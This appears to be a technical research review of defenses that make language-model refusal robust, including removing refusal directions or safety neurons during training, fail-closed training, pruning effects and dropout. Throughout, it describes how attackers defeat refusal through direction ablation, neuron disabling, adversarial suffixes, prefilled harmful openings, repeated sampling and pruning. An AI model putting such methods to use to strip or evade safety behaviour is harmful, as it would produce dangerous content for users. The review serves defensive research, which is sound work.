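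The results at 0.3 suggest that retraining can make refusal depend on a new direction instead of several, which leaves the model vulnerable to removal of that new direction. Removing the original refusal direction succeeded only 11.1% of the time, but removing the direction computed from the retrained model succeeded 73.5% of the time. One possible reason is that a token loses the original direction in only about 3 of 32 layers on average at 0.3, compared with 8 at 0.5.

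The effect of removal also depended on the rest of the training recipe. The suffix search succeeded 62% of the time after training with neither removal nor harmful openings, 50% with either one alone, and 2% with both. Defending against an attacker who wrote the first words of the answer required harmful openings in training, and without them that attack succeeded 83.7% of the time despite the removal.

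These controls make it less likely that fine-tuning alone explains the head-dropout results, but they don't rule it out. On Llama-2-7B, Xie and colleagues found that refusal training alone cut the success rate of requests disguised as code from 49.0% to 0.4%. On Mistral-7B, the same attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time after training with their full method.

Findings also conflict on when to compute the direction. Xie and colleagues got much worse results when they recomputed it during training, but Yu and colleagues recomputed it every four steps and still improved robustness. The two methods differ in so many other details that the cause of the conflict isn't clear.

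### Disabling safety-critical neurons

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, remove neurons rather than a direction, and they remove them gradually. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compare the model's activations on pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts, and select the 1% of neurons in certain MLP layers whose activations differ most. Disable these and repeat, for five rounds in total. This search comes from an attack called TwinBreak.
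2. Freeze all the selected neurons and disable the most important fifth of them.
3. Train the rest of the model to prefer safe answers, and disable another fifth every 200 steps.
4. Switch all the neurons back on after training.

The third step uses direct preference optimization. For each prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

−log σ(β · [log(π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x))])

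where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model, σ is the sigmoid function and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from rejected to preferred answers, relative to the reference. Because the important neurons are missing, the model has to make this shift with other neurons.

The training set had only 1,000 preference pairs about safety and up to 1,000 examples to preserve general abilities. The next table shows results before and after training. Its first three columns give average harmfulness scores, from 0 to 1, on 313 harmful prompts. NeuroStrike is another attack that finds and disables safety-critical neurons. The reworded prompts use ten techniques, such as slang, role-play and appeals to authority.

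| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction removed | Harmful answers to reworded prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% |

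Dashtbani and Dmitrienko reran TwinBreak on the trained models so that the attack could identify new safety-critical neurons. Tripling the number of pruning rounds raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. The improvement also extended to the refusal direction, which the training did not target. The reworded prompts are a weaker test because they come from a fixed collection.

General ability changed little. Scores on four of the five tests moved by less than 4 percentage points, and scores on the fifth, which measures truthfulness, rose by 9 to 14 points. Over-refusal rates were low partly because the training data included 150 prompts from the same benchmark as the 100 test prompts.

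### Random neurons against chosen ones

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran the most useful experiment for separating the effects of dropout from those of targeted removal. They compared variations on Gemma-2-2B, keeping the data and training settings the same and changing only which neurons they disabled and when.

| Neurons disabled during training | TwinBreak score |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 0.71 |
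| None | 0.52 |
| Random neurons | 0.50 |
| All safety-critical neurons from the start | 0.38 |
| Random subsets of the safety-critical neurons | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| All safety-critical neurons, then gradually restored | 0.31 |
| Safety-critical neurons, gradually, most important first | 0.23 |

Preference training alone accounted for 0.19 of the total improvement of 0.48. Disabling random neurons as well added almost nothing, while disabling targeted neurons more than doubled the improvement. Disabling random subsets of the targeted neurons also helped, which fits the results of Xie and colleagues. Random selection seems to do little harm as long as it is limited to the parts that matter.

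This is an incomplete test of dropout. The random version disabled only as many neurons as the search had selected, a few percent of those in the affected layers, and disabled more every 200 steps. Dropout would draw a new set at every step, and head dropout removes half of all the heads. The experiment also covers only one small model and measures success with TwinBreak, the attack whose search had chosen the safety-critical neurons. Random removal might do better against jailbreak prompts, which this comparison didn't include.

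### Building several refusal directions

A model whose refusal has moved to a new direction is still easy to attack. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) addresses this by removing every refusal direction that training has produced so far. In engineering, a fail-closed system stays locked when a part breaks.

Each round begins with a gradient-based search for a direction that triggers refusal when added and prevents it when removed. The method adds this direction to a growing list and computes

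h′ = h − QQᵀh

at every layer and token of the harmful examples. The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span all the directions on the list, so h′ contains nothing along any of them. The model then trains to refuse without those directions. On harmless prompts it keeps all its directions and trains with a KL penalty toward the original model. Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds and kept the version with the lowest attack success on 50 separate prompts.

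Each round used 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless prompts, and each update takes about two forward and two backward passes. Training can use less data, but with a quarter of the data per round, average attack success on Gemma-2-2B was 2.2% instead of 1.1%.

The evaluation is stricter than the one for head dropout. Coalson and Hong optimized three of their six attacks against every model, including the defended ones. They also tested DeepRefusal and latent adversarial training. At each step, latent adversarial training searches for the change in activations most likely to produce a harmful answer and trains the model to refuse despite it. The table gives average attack success, with over-refusal on 50 harmless prompts in brackets.

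| Model | Original | DeepRefusal | Latent adversarial training | Fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% (28%) | 1.9% (40%) | 1.3% (90%) | 1.0% (54%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% (2%) | 1.8% (30%) | 2.0% (40%) | 0.5% (8%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% (2%) | 2.5% (66%) | 3.3% (24%) | 1.1% (12%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% (0%) | 7.4% (38%) | 3.2% (26%) | 4.6% (24%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% (6%) | 2.7% (28%) | 0.6% (14%) | 1.1% (4%) |

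Fail-closed training had the lowest average, 1.6% across all models and attacks, but the difference from latent adversarial training (2.1%) was not statistically significant. Its clearer advantage is that it usually causes less over-refusal. Even so, Llama-2-7B refused nearly twice as many of the harmless prompts as before, and Gemma-2-9B went from refusing none to almost a quarter.

### Does redundancy explain the robustness?

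Coalson and Hong tested whether the new directions act as backups. In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions at once raised attack success on plain harmful prompts from 0% to only 1%. They then trained a variant that removed only the newest direction in each round. Although several of its directions could also trigger refusal by themselves, removing all ten raised attack success to 97%. The model therefore learned to refuse without the old directions only when training removed them all together. On Gemma-2-2B, jailbreaks succeeded about five times as often against this variant as against the full method.

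The ten directions provide only partial backup. Directions six to ten were barely active on harmful prompts. A new search in the finished Llama-3-8B model also found a direction whose removal produced harmful answers 17% of the time, far below the original model's 93%.

Results from latent adversarial training are the best evidence against redundancy as the main explanation for jailbreak resistance. Models trained this way resisted jailbreaks almost as well on average as models given fail-closed training, but removing one refusal direction afterward raised attack success to 51.5% on Llama-3-8B and 56.5% on Gemma-2-2B. After fail-closed training, attacks that removed the corresponding direction never succeeded on either model. A model can evidently resist most jailbreak prompts while depending heavily on a single direction. Redundancy may be one way to achieve that resistance, but training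 against well-chosen disturbances seems to work without it.

Redundant refusal mechanisms also fail when one attack defeats all of them. After fail-closed training, Llama-3-8B still gave harmful answers at least 83.5% of the time when an attacker wrote the first few words of the answer. The method had taught the model several ways to begin a refusal but not how to recover from a harmful beginning. DeepRefusal trains the model on such beginnings, and in tests by Xie and colleagues, the same attack on Llama-3-8B then succeeded 0.4% of the time.

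Later fine-tuning could be another shared weakness, since training on harmful answers can change every refusal mechanism at once. Xie and colleagues exclude fine-tuning attacks, as do Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, and Coalson and Hong don't report any, so it is unclear whether backup mechanisms would delay the loss of refusal that happens quickly in ordinary models.

### Ordinary dropout and noise at inference

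Tests of ordinary dropout are much harder to find. Coalson and Hong used a dropout rate of 0.05 in all their LoRA runs but never varied it. LoRA training matched full fine-tuning on attack success and reduced over-refusal on Gemma-2-9B, but the adapter's limited size, rather than dropout, could easily explain this. A sweep of ordinary or LoRA dropout rates during safety training, measuring jailbreaks and over-refusal, would take little compute, but no one seems to have prioritized one.

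There is a mathematical reason to expect a weaker effect than from targeted removal. Because ordinary dropout preserves averages, it only makes the component along the refusal direction noisier. If the direction is spread evenly over d dimensions, the standard deviation of that noise is

√(p / (1 − p)) · ‖h‖ / √d

where p is now the dropout rate and ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector. With a rate of 0.1 and 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.5% of ‖h‖. In the Llama-3-8B model of Coalson and Hong, the active refusal directions had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.08 with activations on harmful prompts, so the refusal component was about 7% or 8% of ‖h‖. Dropout would typically change it by about a fifteenth of its size, whereas targeted removal deletes it. This rough estimate covers a single use of dropout on the activations and ignores how the effects build up across layers.

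Defenses can also add noise when a model answers prompts. SmoothLLM, which Dashtbani and Dmitrienko describe in their review of defenses, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and returns an answer consistent with the majority. It relies on the fact that adversarial strings often stop working after small changes. Leaving dropout on would add noise to the network instead of the prompt, but safety tests of this are also hard to find.

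Without a vote, random answers could help an attacker, who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Coalson and Hong measured a similar problem with random changes to the prompt. Against their defended Llama-2-7B model, attack success was 8.4% after 1,200 variations and 14.0% after 7,200. A majority vote would make a lucky answer less useful, but the operator would have to generate several answers to every prompt, including harmless ones.

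## Pruning and sparse architectures

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko disabled neurons during safety training so that a model would learn to refuse without them, then switched them back on. By contrast, engineers usually prune a finished model to make it smaller or faster, and they remove the weights permanently. One early study found that mild pruning of this kind made a model refuse more jailbreaks. Later tests mostly used heavier pruning, and refusal usually weakened.

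### How Wanda chooses weights

Much of this research uses Wanda, a pruning method that needs no further training. It runs a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model and gives each weight the score

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

Here W_ij is the weight connecting input j to output i. The norm ‖X_j‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over all tokens in the sample, measures how active that input is. For each output, Wanda ranks the weights that feed into it and sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero.

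Suppose an output has only four weights, and an engineer wants to remove half of them.

| Weight | Norm of its input | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4.0 |
| −0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |

Wanda removes the weights 0.9 and −0.1. Magnitude pruning, an older method that considers only the size of each weight, would remove 0.2 and −0.1. Wanda removes the 0.9 weight because its input is close to zero in the calibration data, so removing it barely changes the output.

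This scoring can remove weights that matter for safety. The input to the 0.9 weight might be active mainly on harmful requests, and the calibration data might contain none. If the data did include harmful requests, the input's norm might be 10 instead of 1. The score would then be 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the weight would stay.

### The claim that pruning protects

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, used Wanda to prune three chat models with 7 billion parameters: Llama-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers, without further training. To test the models, they wrote 225 harmful tasks on topics such as misinformation, cybercrime and drugs, and put each into ten jailbreak templates, making 2,250 prompts.

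Llama-2's refusals rose by an average of 8.5% across the five categories of harm. Its resistance was highest with 20% of the attention weights removed, and with 30% removed it was lower than the original model's. Vicuna improved moderately. Mistral, which refused least to begin with, hardly changed.

Broken answers don't explain the gain. Hasan and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT-3.5 to sort the responses into refusals, inadequate attempts and successful answers, and they counted inadequate attempts as successful jailbreaks, so a model that produced gibberish would have scored badly. General ability also held up fairly well. At 20% sparsity, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 47.5% on a broad test of knowledge and from 19.7% to 18.2% on math problems. But none of the benchmarks measured over-refusal, so the pruned model may have become more cautious about everything.

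The main result is also less certain than 2,250 prompts would suggest, because they all share ten templates. If pruning made Llama-2 refuse every prompt that used just one template that had previously always worked, refusals would rise by 10 percentage points, but the improvement would be limited to that template.

Two further tests add little support. In one, Hasan and colleagues put requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts, into their templates. The original Llama-2 refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts. The pruned versions refused 5,704 at 10% sparsity, 5,706 at 20% and 5,695 at 30%. The best pruned version therefore failed to refuse 14 prompts, compared with 21 for the original. Even if all the prompts were independent, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The original model also refused so often that it had almost no room to improve.

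The other test ran an automated search for adversarial suffixes separately against each version of Llama-2, but it covered only ten harmful requests.

| Attention weights removed | Successful attacks out of 10 | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | – |
| 10% | 5 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 4 | 1.00 |

Hasan and colleagues call the result at 30% sparsity statistically significant. Their p-value matches a test that relies on a large-sample approximation, and ten prompts per group are too few for that. A two-sided Fisher exact test, which works for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.09. Because they tested four sparsity levels, a simple correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125. Across all four pruned versions, the attack succeeded 13 times out of 40 (33%), compared with 40% for the original model.

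The pattern is also strange, because protection appears at 30%, where the templates worked better than on the original model, and disappears again at 40%. Hasan and colleagues suggest that a stronger attack calls for stronger regularization, but this doesn't explain why 40% gave no protection, and the zero at 30% was probably mostly luck.

### The regularization explanation

Hasan and colleagues propose that mild pruning helps because it acts as a regularizer, so the pruned model generalizes better from its safety training to the unfamiliar style of a jailbreak. They support this with measurements on Llama-2 and an experiment on a much simpler model.

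The most interesting measurement concerns attention. After pruning, each token spread its attention over fewer other tokens. Hasan and colleagues then separated every prompt into the harmful task and the template around it, and calculated

attention from task tokens to task tokens / all attention from task tokens

A higher value means the template draws less of the model's attention away from the harmful request. The value rose with pruning and peaked at 20% sparsity, where refusals also peaked. This fits the explanation, but the comparison uses averages at only a few sparsity levels. The evidence would be more convincing if the prompts with the largest shift in attention were also the ones the pruned model newly refused.

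Hasan and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. When the original model and the 20% sparse model gave a harmful task the same perplexity, the sparse model gave higher perplexity than the original to versions of the task inside jailbreak templates. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to artificial language. However, pruning could have the same effect by slightly damaging the model, if the damage hurts the prediction of unusual text most. A model also doesn't refuse a prompt just because it predicts the prompt poorly.

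Finally, they fitted linear regressions to artificial data with correlated inputs and used Wanda to remove 30% of the coefficients. The average error on new data fell in 11 of 12 settings. The improvement was statistically significant in 9 of them, where it was at most about 2%. The new data also came from the same random process as the training data, whereas attackers write jailbreaks to be unlike anything in the safety data. The experiment shows that Wanda can regularize a model, but it is weak evidence about refusal.

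Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, expect nearly the opposite. They argue that pruning scores mostly reflect ordinary language modeling, so weights that matter only for safety look unimportant and pruning breaks up the circuits they belong to. They also argue that sparse attention matrices blur a model's attention, so it loses track of earlier safety instructions. Their experiments vary quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, rather than pruning, so they test neither claim. The claim about blurred attention conflicts with the measurements on Llama-2, at least for mild pruning, while the claim about overlooked safety weights fits the results of heavier pruning better.

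### Removing half of the weights

The 2:4 pattern removes two of every four weights, a much larger share than Hasan and colleagues removed. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) applied it to three 13-billion-parameter models using Wanda, magnitude pruning and SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones. The table shows how Wanda changed the scores, in points out of 100. Positive numbers are improvements.

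| Model | General knowledge | Adversarially altered sentences | Ethics | Avoiding toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat | −17.9 | +2.4 | −31.8 | −31.7 |
| Llama-2, without chat training | −21.0 | −1.8 | −17.8 | +3.4 |
| Vicuna | −19.0 | +16.5 | +22.3 | +12.4 |

In the ethics test, a model must recognize immoral actions, sometimes despite a prompt designed to mislead it. After pruning, Llama-2 Chat became much worse at this and at avoiding toxic text. Vicuna improved at both, although its score for rejecting stereotypes fell by 38 points. Hong and colleagues warn that some of these scores are biased because pruning changed how often a model gave a usable answer.

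They compare the gain on adversarially altered sentences with the jailbreak result of Hasan and colleagues. The comparison is loose because, in the altered-sentence test, the model only classifies subtly changed sentences, for example by sentiment, and has nothing to refuse.

Quantizing a model's weights from 16 bits to 8 also halves its size, yet Hong and colleagues found that it lowered scores by less than 3 points on every test. Making a model smaller therefore doesn't have to damage its safety behavior, although removing half of its weights often does.

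Tests of newer models show how much the pattern of zeros matters. *UNICOMP* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger) measured how often two pruned models refused plainly harmful requests. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested moral judgment in the same two models, but not refusal. It also tested a 4:8 pattern, which has four nonzero weights in every group of eight. All the pruning in the table was done with Wanda.

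| Pattern | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests refused | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests refused | Llama-3.1-8B, ethics | Qwen2.5-7B, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pruned | 87.0% | 91.0% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Unstructured | 77.9% | 85.9% | 77.2% | 84.4% |
| 4:8 | not tested | not tested | 75.0% | 83.9% |
| 2:4 | 59.5% | 83.8% | 59.6% | 82.2% |

Llama's refusal rate fell much more than Qwen's, and most of the drop came with 2:4, the strictest pattern. This is probably because 2:4 pruning has to remove two of every four neighboring weights, even if three of them matter. Among eight neighboring weights, 2:4 allows 36 arrangements of zeros and 4:8 allows 70, while unstructured pruning can also take the zeros from elsewhere. SparseGPT reduced the loss in Llama, which still refused 68.3% of harmful requests with the 2:4 pattern. Qwen refused 79.4% with SparseGPT, slightly less than with Wanda.

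Average safety scores can hide damage from pruning. Von Rad and colleagues give Llama an overall safety score of 100.67 after unstructured pruning with Wanda, where 100 means no loss, even though the model refused about 9 percentage points fewer harmful requests. Higher scores on jailbreaks and on a test of over-refusal offset this drop. The jailbreak scores are also unreliable, because the classifier that judged those answers agreed with humans in only 61.5% of the cases they checked, and several differently pruned models have identical scores.

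Lin and colleagues' averages have a similar problem. When Llama was pruned with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern, its fairness score rose from 36.0% to 72.0%, while its scores for ethics, privacy and robustness fell. A damaged model may look fair only because its outputs no longer show clear preferences.

### Choosing weights with harmful prompts

Because Wanda uses calibration data to determine which weights to remove, adding harmful prompts to that data should protect refusal. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by removing half the weights from two chat models. They calibrated one version of each model on 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, minus any that Llama-2 had answered, together with Llama-2's refusals. They calibrated another on ordinary instructions, with all safety-related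 ones removed. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the refusal directions of the pruned and original models.

| Model | Calibration data | Attack success, plain prompts | Attack success, adversarial suffixes | Similarity of refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | not pruned | 16% | 9% | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | refusals | 17% | 13% | 0.35 |
| Llama-2-7B | ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% | 0.54 |
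| Llama-2-7B | none (magnitude pruning) | 60% | 35% | 0.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | not pruned | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | refusals | 1% | 4% | 0.73 |
| Llama-3-8B | ordinary instructions | 4% | 13% | 0.90 |

In both models, calibrating on refusals prevented most of the increase in successful attacks with adversarial suffixes. Compared with ordinary calibration data, it lowered average accuracy on five language tests by 1.7 percentage points for Llama-2 and 0.3 points for Llama-3. The attack test used only 100 prompts, so differences of a few points could be noise. Chhabra and Khalili counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, which probably exaggerates the harm done by magnitude pruning, since some of those answers may have been useless. They also didn't check whether calibrating on refusals alone makes a model refuse harmless requests.

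In every pruned model, removing a single direction could still turn refusal off, and adding it could turn refusal on. Chhabra and Khalili argue that pruning weakens safety because it changes this direction, while quantization leaves it nearly unchanged, with similarities to the original of 0.99 or more.

Their results don't fit this explanation very well. Calibrating on refusals changed the direction more than calibrating on ordinary instructions, yet it produced safer models. Part of the apparent change may also come from the method. For each model, they chose the layer and token position where the direction worked best, and these often differed before and after pruning. Directions from different places in a network can differ even if pruning has changed nothing.

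The original direction was still useful for repair. Chhabra and Khalili changed the weights of one layer to slightly strengthen its output along that direction. This lowered the success rate of adversarial suffixes by 41% in relative terms in Llama-2 calibrated on ordinary instructions, with almost no effect on accuracy. It didn't lower the success rate in Llama-3 calibrated on refusals.

Other researchers protect safety-critical components during pruning or restore them afterwards. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), Llama-2-7B-Chat pruned at a ratio of 0.3 failed to refuse 35.3% of the time with the ordinary method and 21.6% with one that preserves the circuits behind refusal. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) restores safety-critical neurons in pruned models that process both images and text. Safety recovered most in models that had lost half their weights.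 These repairs suggest that ordinary pruning often damages refusal because its scores don't account for safety, rather than because a smaller model lacks the capacity for it.

### Removing whole layers and retraining

Depth pruning removes entire transformer layers, so the smaller model runs faster on any hardware. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) tested it on four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They scored each layer by one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, and removed the layers that changed their input least. Llama-3.2 and OLMo-2 each lost 2 of 16 layers, SmolLM2 lost 4 of 24, and Qwen2.5 lost 7 of 28.

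After layer pruning, all four models refused fewer of the 100 unsafe prompts. Refusal rates ranged from 66% to 97% before pruning and from 29% to 51% afterwards, even though the sample used to score the layers included examples from the safety data. A few harmful prompts in the sample evidently aren't enough to preserve refusal when the method can only keep or discard whole layers.

These models lost other abilities along with refusal, keeping at most 7% of their original scores on math and on calling software tools correctly. Dhoka and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of 27 phrases near the beginning, and they didn't judge whether the other answers were harmful. Some of those other answers may therefore have been nonsense. Removing only one layer from Llama-3.2 did much less damage, and the model kept at least three-quarters of its score on every ability except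 math.

Engineers usually retrain a model after pruning it. Dhoka and colleagues did so on answers that the original model had written, using LoRA adapters in most runs. One training mixture had equal shares of six kinds of data, including harmful requests mixed with harmless ones. They also tested a planner that ran short trials and then set the share of each kind. For Qwen2.5, the planner set the share of safety data to zero.

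| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, original | 97% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5, retrained without safety data | 50% | 6% |
| SmolLM2, retrained on equal shares | 75% | 21% |
| SmolLM2, retrained on a planned mixture | 43% | 8% |

The planner relied on a balanced score, the average of the percentage of unsafe prompts refused and the percentage of harmless prompts answered. The original Qwen2.5 refused 97% of unsafe prompts and answered 49% of harmless ones, for a score of 73%. After retraining without safety data, it refused 50% and answered 94%, so the score barely moved, to 72%, even though the model stopped refusing nearly half of the unsafe prompts. With equal shares of data, Qwen2.5 again over-refused, rejecting 59% of harmless prompts. Retraining can restore refusal, but the restored behavior depends on the data, including any over-refusal in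 the original model's answers.

### Why the results differ

The amount of pruning probably explains most of the disagreement. Attention layers hold about a third of the weights in Llama-2-7B, so removing 20% of the attention weights removes only 6% or 7% of the model. The 2:4 pattern removes half of the weights in every layer that uses it. Damage also grows faster than the share of weights removed. In *Beyond Perplexity* (2024), raising magnitude pruning from 10% to 30% increased perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.36 to 5.64, but raising it to 50% increased perplexity to 7.58. Mild pruning could therefore bring a small benefit even if heavy pruning causes a large loss.

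Which layers are pruned may also matter. Llama-2 resisted jailbreaks better when Hasan and colleagues pruned only its attention layers than when they pruned its MLPs or all of its layers. This fits the transplant experiments of Zong and colleagues, in which MLP weights carried over far more refusals than attention weights did. Pruning only attention may leave most of the weights that produce refusals intact while changing how strongly a jailbreak template distracts the model.

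The role of a model's initial safety is less clear. Hasan and colleagues found that the safest of their three models gained most from mild pruning, perhaps because Mistral had too little refusal behavior to strengthen. Hong and colleagues pruned more heavily, and Llama-2 Chat lost over 30 points on ethics and toxicity while Vicuna gained on both. Models that start out safer may gain more from mild pruning and lose more from heavy pruning, but each study tested only three models, which also differ in their training data, so the evidence is too limited to establish this.

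A single experiment could separate most of these factors. It would remove between 5% and 50% of the weights from one chat model's attention layers, MLPs or both, and repeat each cut with and without harmful prompts in the calibration data. It would then test each version for over-refusal and against jailbreaks optimized for that version. Until someone reports the results of such an experiment, I'd treat the protective effect of mild pruning as a plausible finding about one model and ten templates.

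### Models that are sparse by design

Pruning removes weights from a model that has already learned to refuse. A mixture-of-experts model learns to refuse with its sparse structure in place, so it could behave quite differently from a pruned model. Chhabra and Khalili say it is unclear whether their findings about refusal directions apply to mixture-of-experts models.

Pruning affects mixture-of-experts models differently from dense ones. Von Rad and colleagues used Wanda to remove half of the weights from a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Its perplexity rose only from 6.09 to 6.23, while that of the dense Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.61 to 8.61. The larger model evidently didn't need many of its weights to predict text. But this test didn't cover safety, and a model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even if its perplexity stays the same.

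Calibration data also covers a mixture-of-experts model less evenly, because each expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to it. Suppose one expert mostly handles harmful requests. Ordinary calibration text would rarely reach it, so Wanda would rank its weights using only a handful of tokens. Wanda removes the same share of weights for every output, so this expert wouldn't lose more than the others, but it could easily lose weights it needs to handle those requests.

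Even without pruning, routing could help or hurt refusal. One guess is that safety training mainly changes the experts that process short, direct questions in English, so a jailbreak in another language might reach experts it barely changed. But every token passes through the same attention layers, so another guess is that these layers carry most of the information about harm and the choice of experts hardly matters.

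A fair test of whether a mixture-of-experts architecture affects the robustness of safety behavior would give sparse and dense models the same training data and the same safety training, since released models usually differ in both. It would also need two dense models, one with as many parameters as the mixture-of-experts model has in total and one with as many as it uses per token. Otherwise a difference in capacity could look like an effect of sparsity. The test should also vary the number of passes through the safety data, because Jha and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models start to overfit after fewer repetitions than dense ones.

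Weight-sparse transformers would allow a more direct test of whether a compact refusal mechanism is fragile. Researchers could give safety training to a weight-sparse model and a dense one with the same pretraining loss, then count how many weights they have to remove before each stops refusing. They would need to keep the zero weights at zero during safety training, because ordinary fine-tuning would make the sparse model dense again. An attacker who fine-tunes the model could ignore that limit and use the empty connections to bypass the refusal circuit.

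## Evidence from image classifiers and game-playing agents

Many rules fit a language model's safety dataset, and researchers rarely know all of them. With an image collection or a simple game, they can build in an intended rule and a shortcut that agree on almost all the training data. They can then vary the regularizer and test which rule the model follows when the two disagree. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2018 to 2022 and used networks far smaller than today's language models, but several papers from 2025 and 2026 refine their conclusions.

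### Strong regularization and the smallest group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used three datasets with a known shortcut:

- Waterbirds combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually gives the answer away. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
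- CelebA contains faces of celebrities. The model has to recognize blond hair, and gender is the shortcut. Blond men appear in 1,387 of 162,770 training images.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences. The model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" are a shortcut because they often appear in contradictions.

Sagawa and colleagues divided each dataset into groups by correct answer and shortcut, then measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst. They compared ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss, with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of the worst group:

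min over θ of max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here g is a group and ℓ is the loss on one example. They also raised the L2 penalty from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. With their form of gradient descent, an L2 penalty acts much like weight decay. In other runs they stopped training early, which also regularizes a model. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets.

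| Objective and regularization | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard | 60.0% (97.3%) | 41.1% (94.8%) | 65.7% (82.5%) |
| Group DRO, standard | 76.9% (97.4%) | 41.1% (94.7%) | 66.4% (82.0%) |
| Ordinary, strong L2 | 21.3% (95.7%) | 37.8% (95.8%) | not given |
| Group DRO, strong L2 | 84.6% (96.6%) | 86.7% (93.5%) | not given |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 6.7% (93.8%) | 25.0% (94.6%) | 66.0% (82.8%) |
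| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% (93.2%) | 88.3% (91.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

On CelebA, neither strong L2 regularization nor group DRO improved worst-group accuracy on its own, but together they more than doubled it. On Waterbirds, strong L2 regularization alone greatly reduced worst-group accuracy. Group DRO alone increased it, although the paper describes group DRO alone as bringing no improvement.

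With standard regularization, the networks fit nearly every training example, so the worst group's training loss was already close to zero and group DRO could improve little. A strong L2 penalty forces the network to get some examples wrong. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images, so ordinary training can misclassify them with almost no effect on the average loss. With the strong penalty, ordinary training classified just 35.7% of its worst group correctly even on the training data, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

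The text results are less encouraging for weight decay. Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger L2 penalty gave similar or worse results for BERT, the language model they trained on MultiNLI. BERT still learned the shortcut with its default dropout, though they didn't vary the dropout rate. Training on all groups equally often worked well on the image datasets but not on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly lower than with ordinary training.

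### Newer tests of weight decay

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, applied weight decay only to a network's final layer and kept the ordinary objective. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was higher than with ordinary training (78.9% against 70.0%), but average accuracy was lower (89.7% against 97.1%). On CelebA, worst-group accuracy hardly differed (44.8% against 45.0%). The figures for ordinary training come from earlier papers, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

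Weight decay may have avoided the collapse on Waterbirds because it was not applied to the rest of the network. Wen and colleagues also stopped training when worst-group accuracy on separate validation data was highest, which requires group labels even if training doesn't. Their method, which penalizes the final layer's activations, reached 52.6% on CelebA with the ordinary objective and 91.4% with group DRO. Group DRO without this penalty reached 86.3%, so most of the improvement again came from an objective that targets the worst group.

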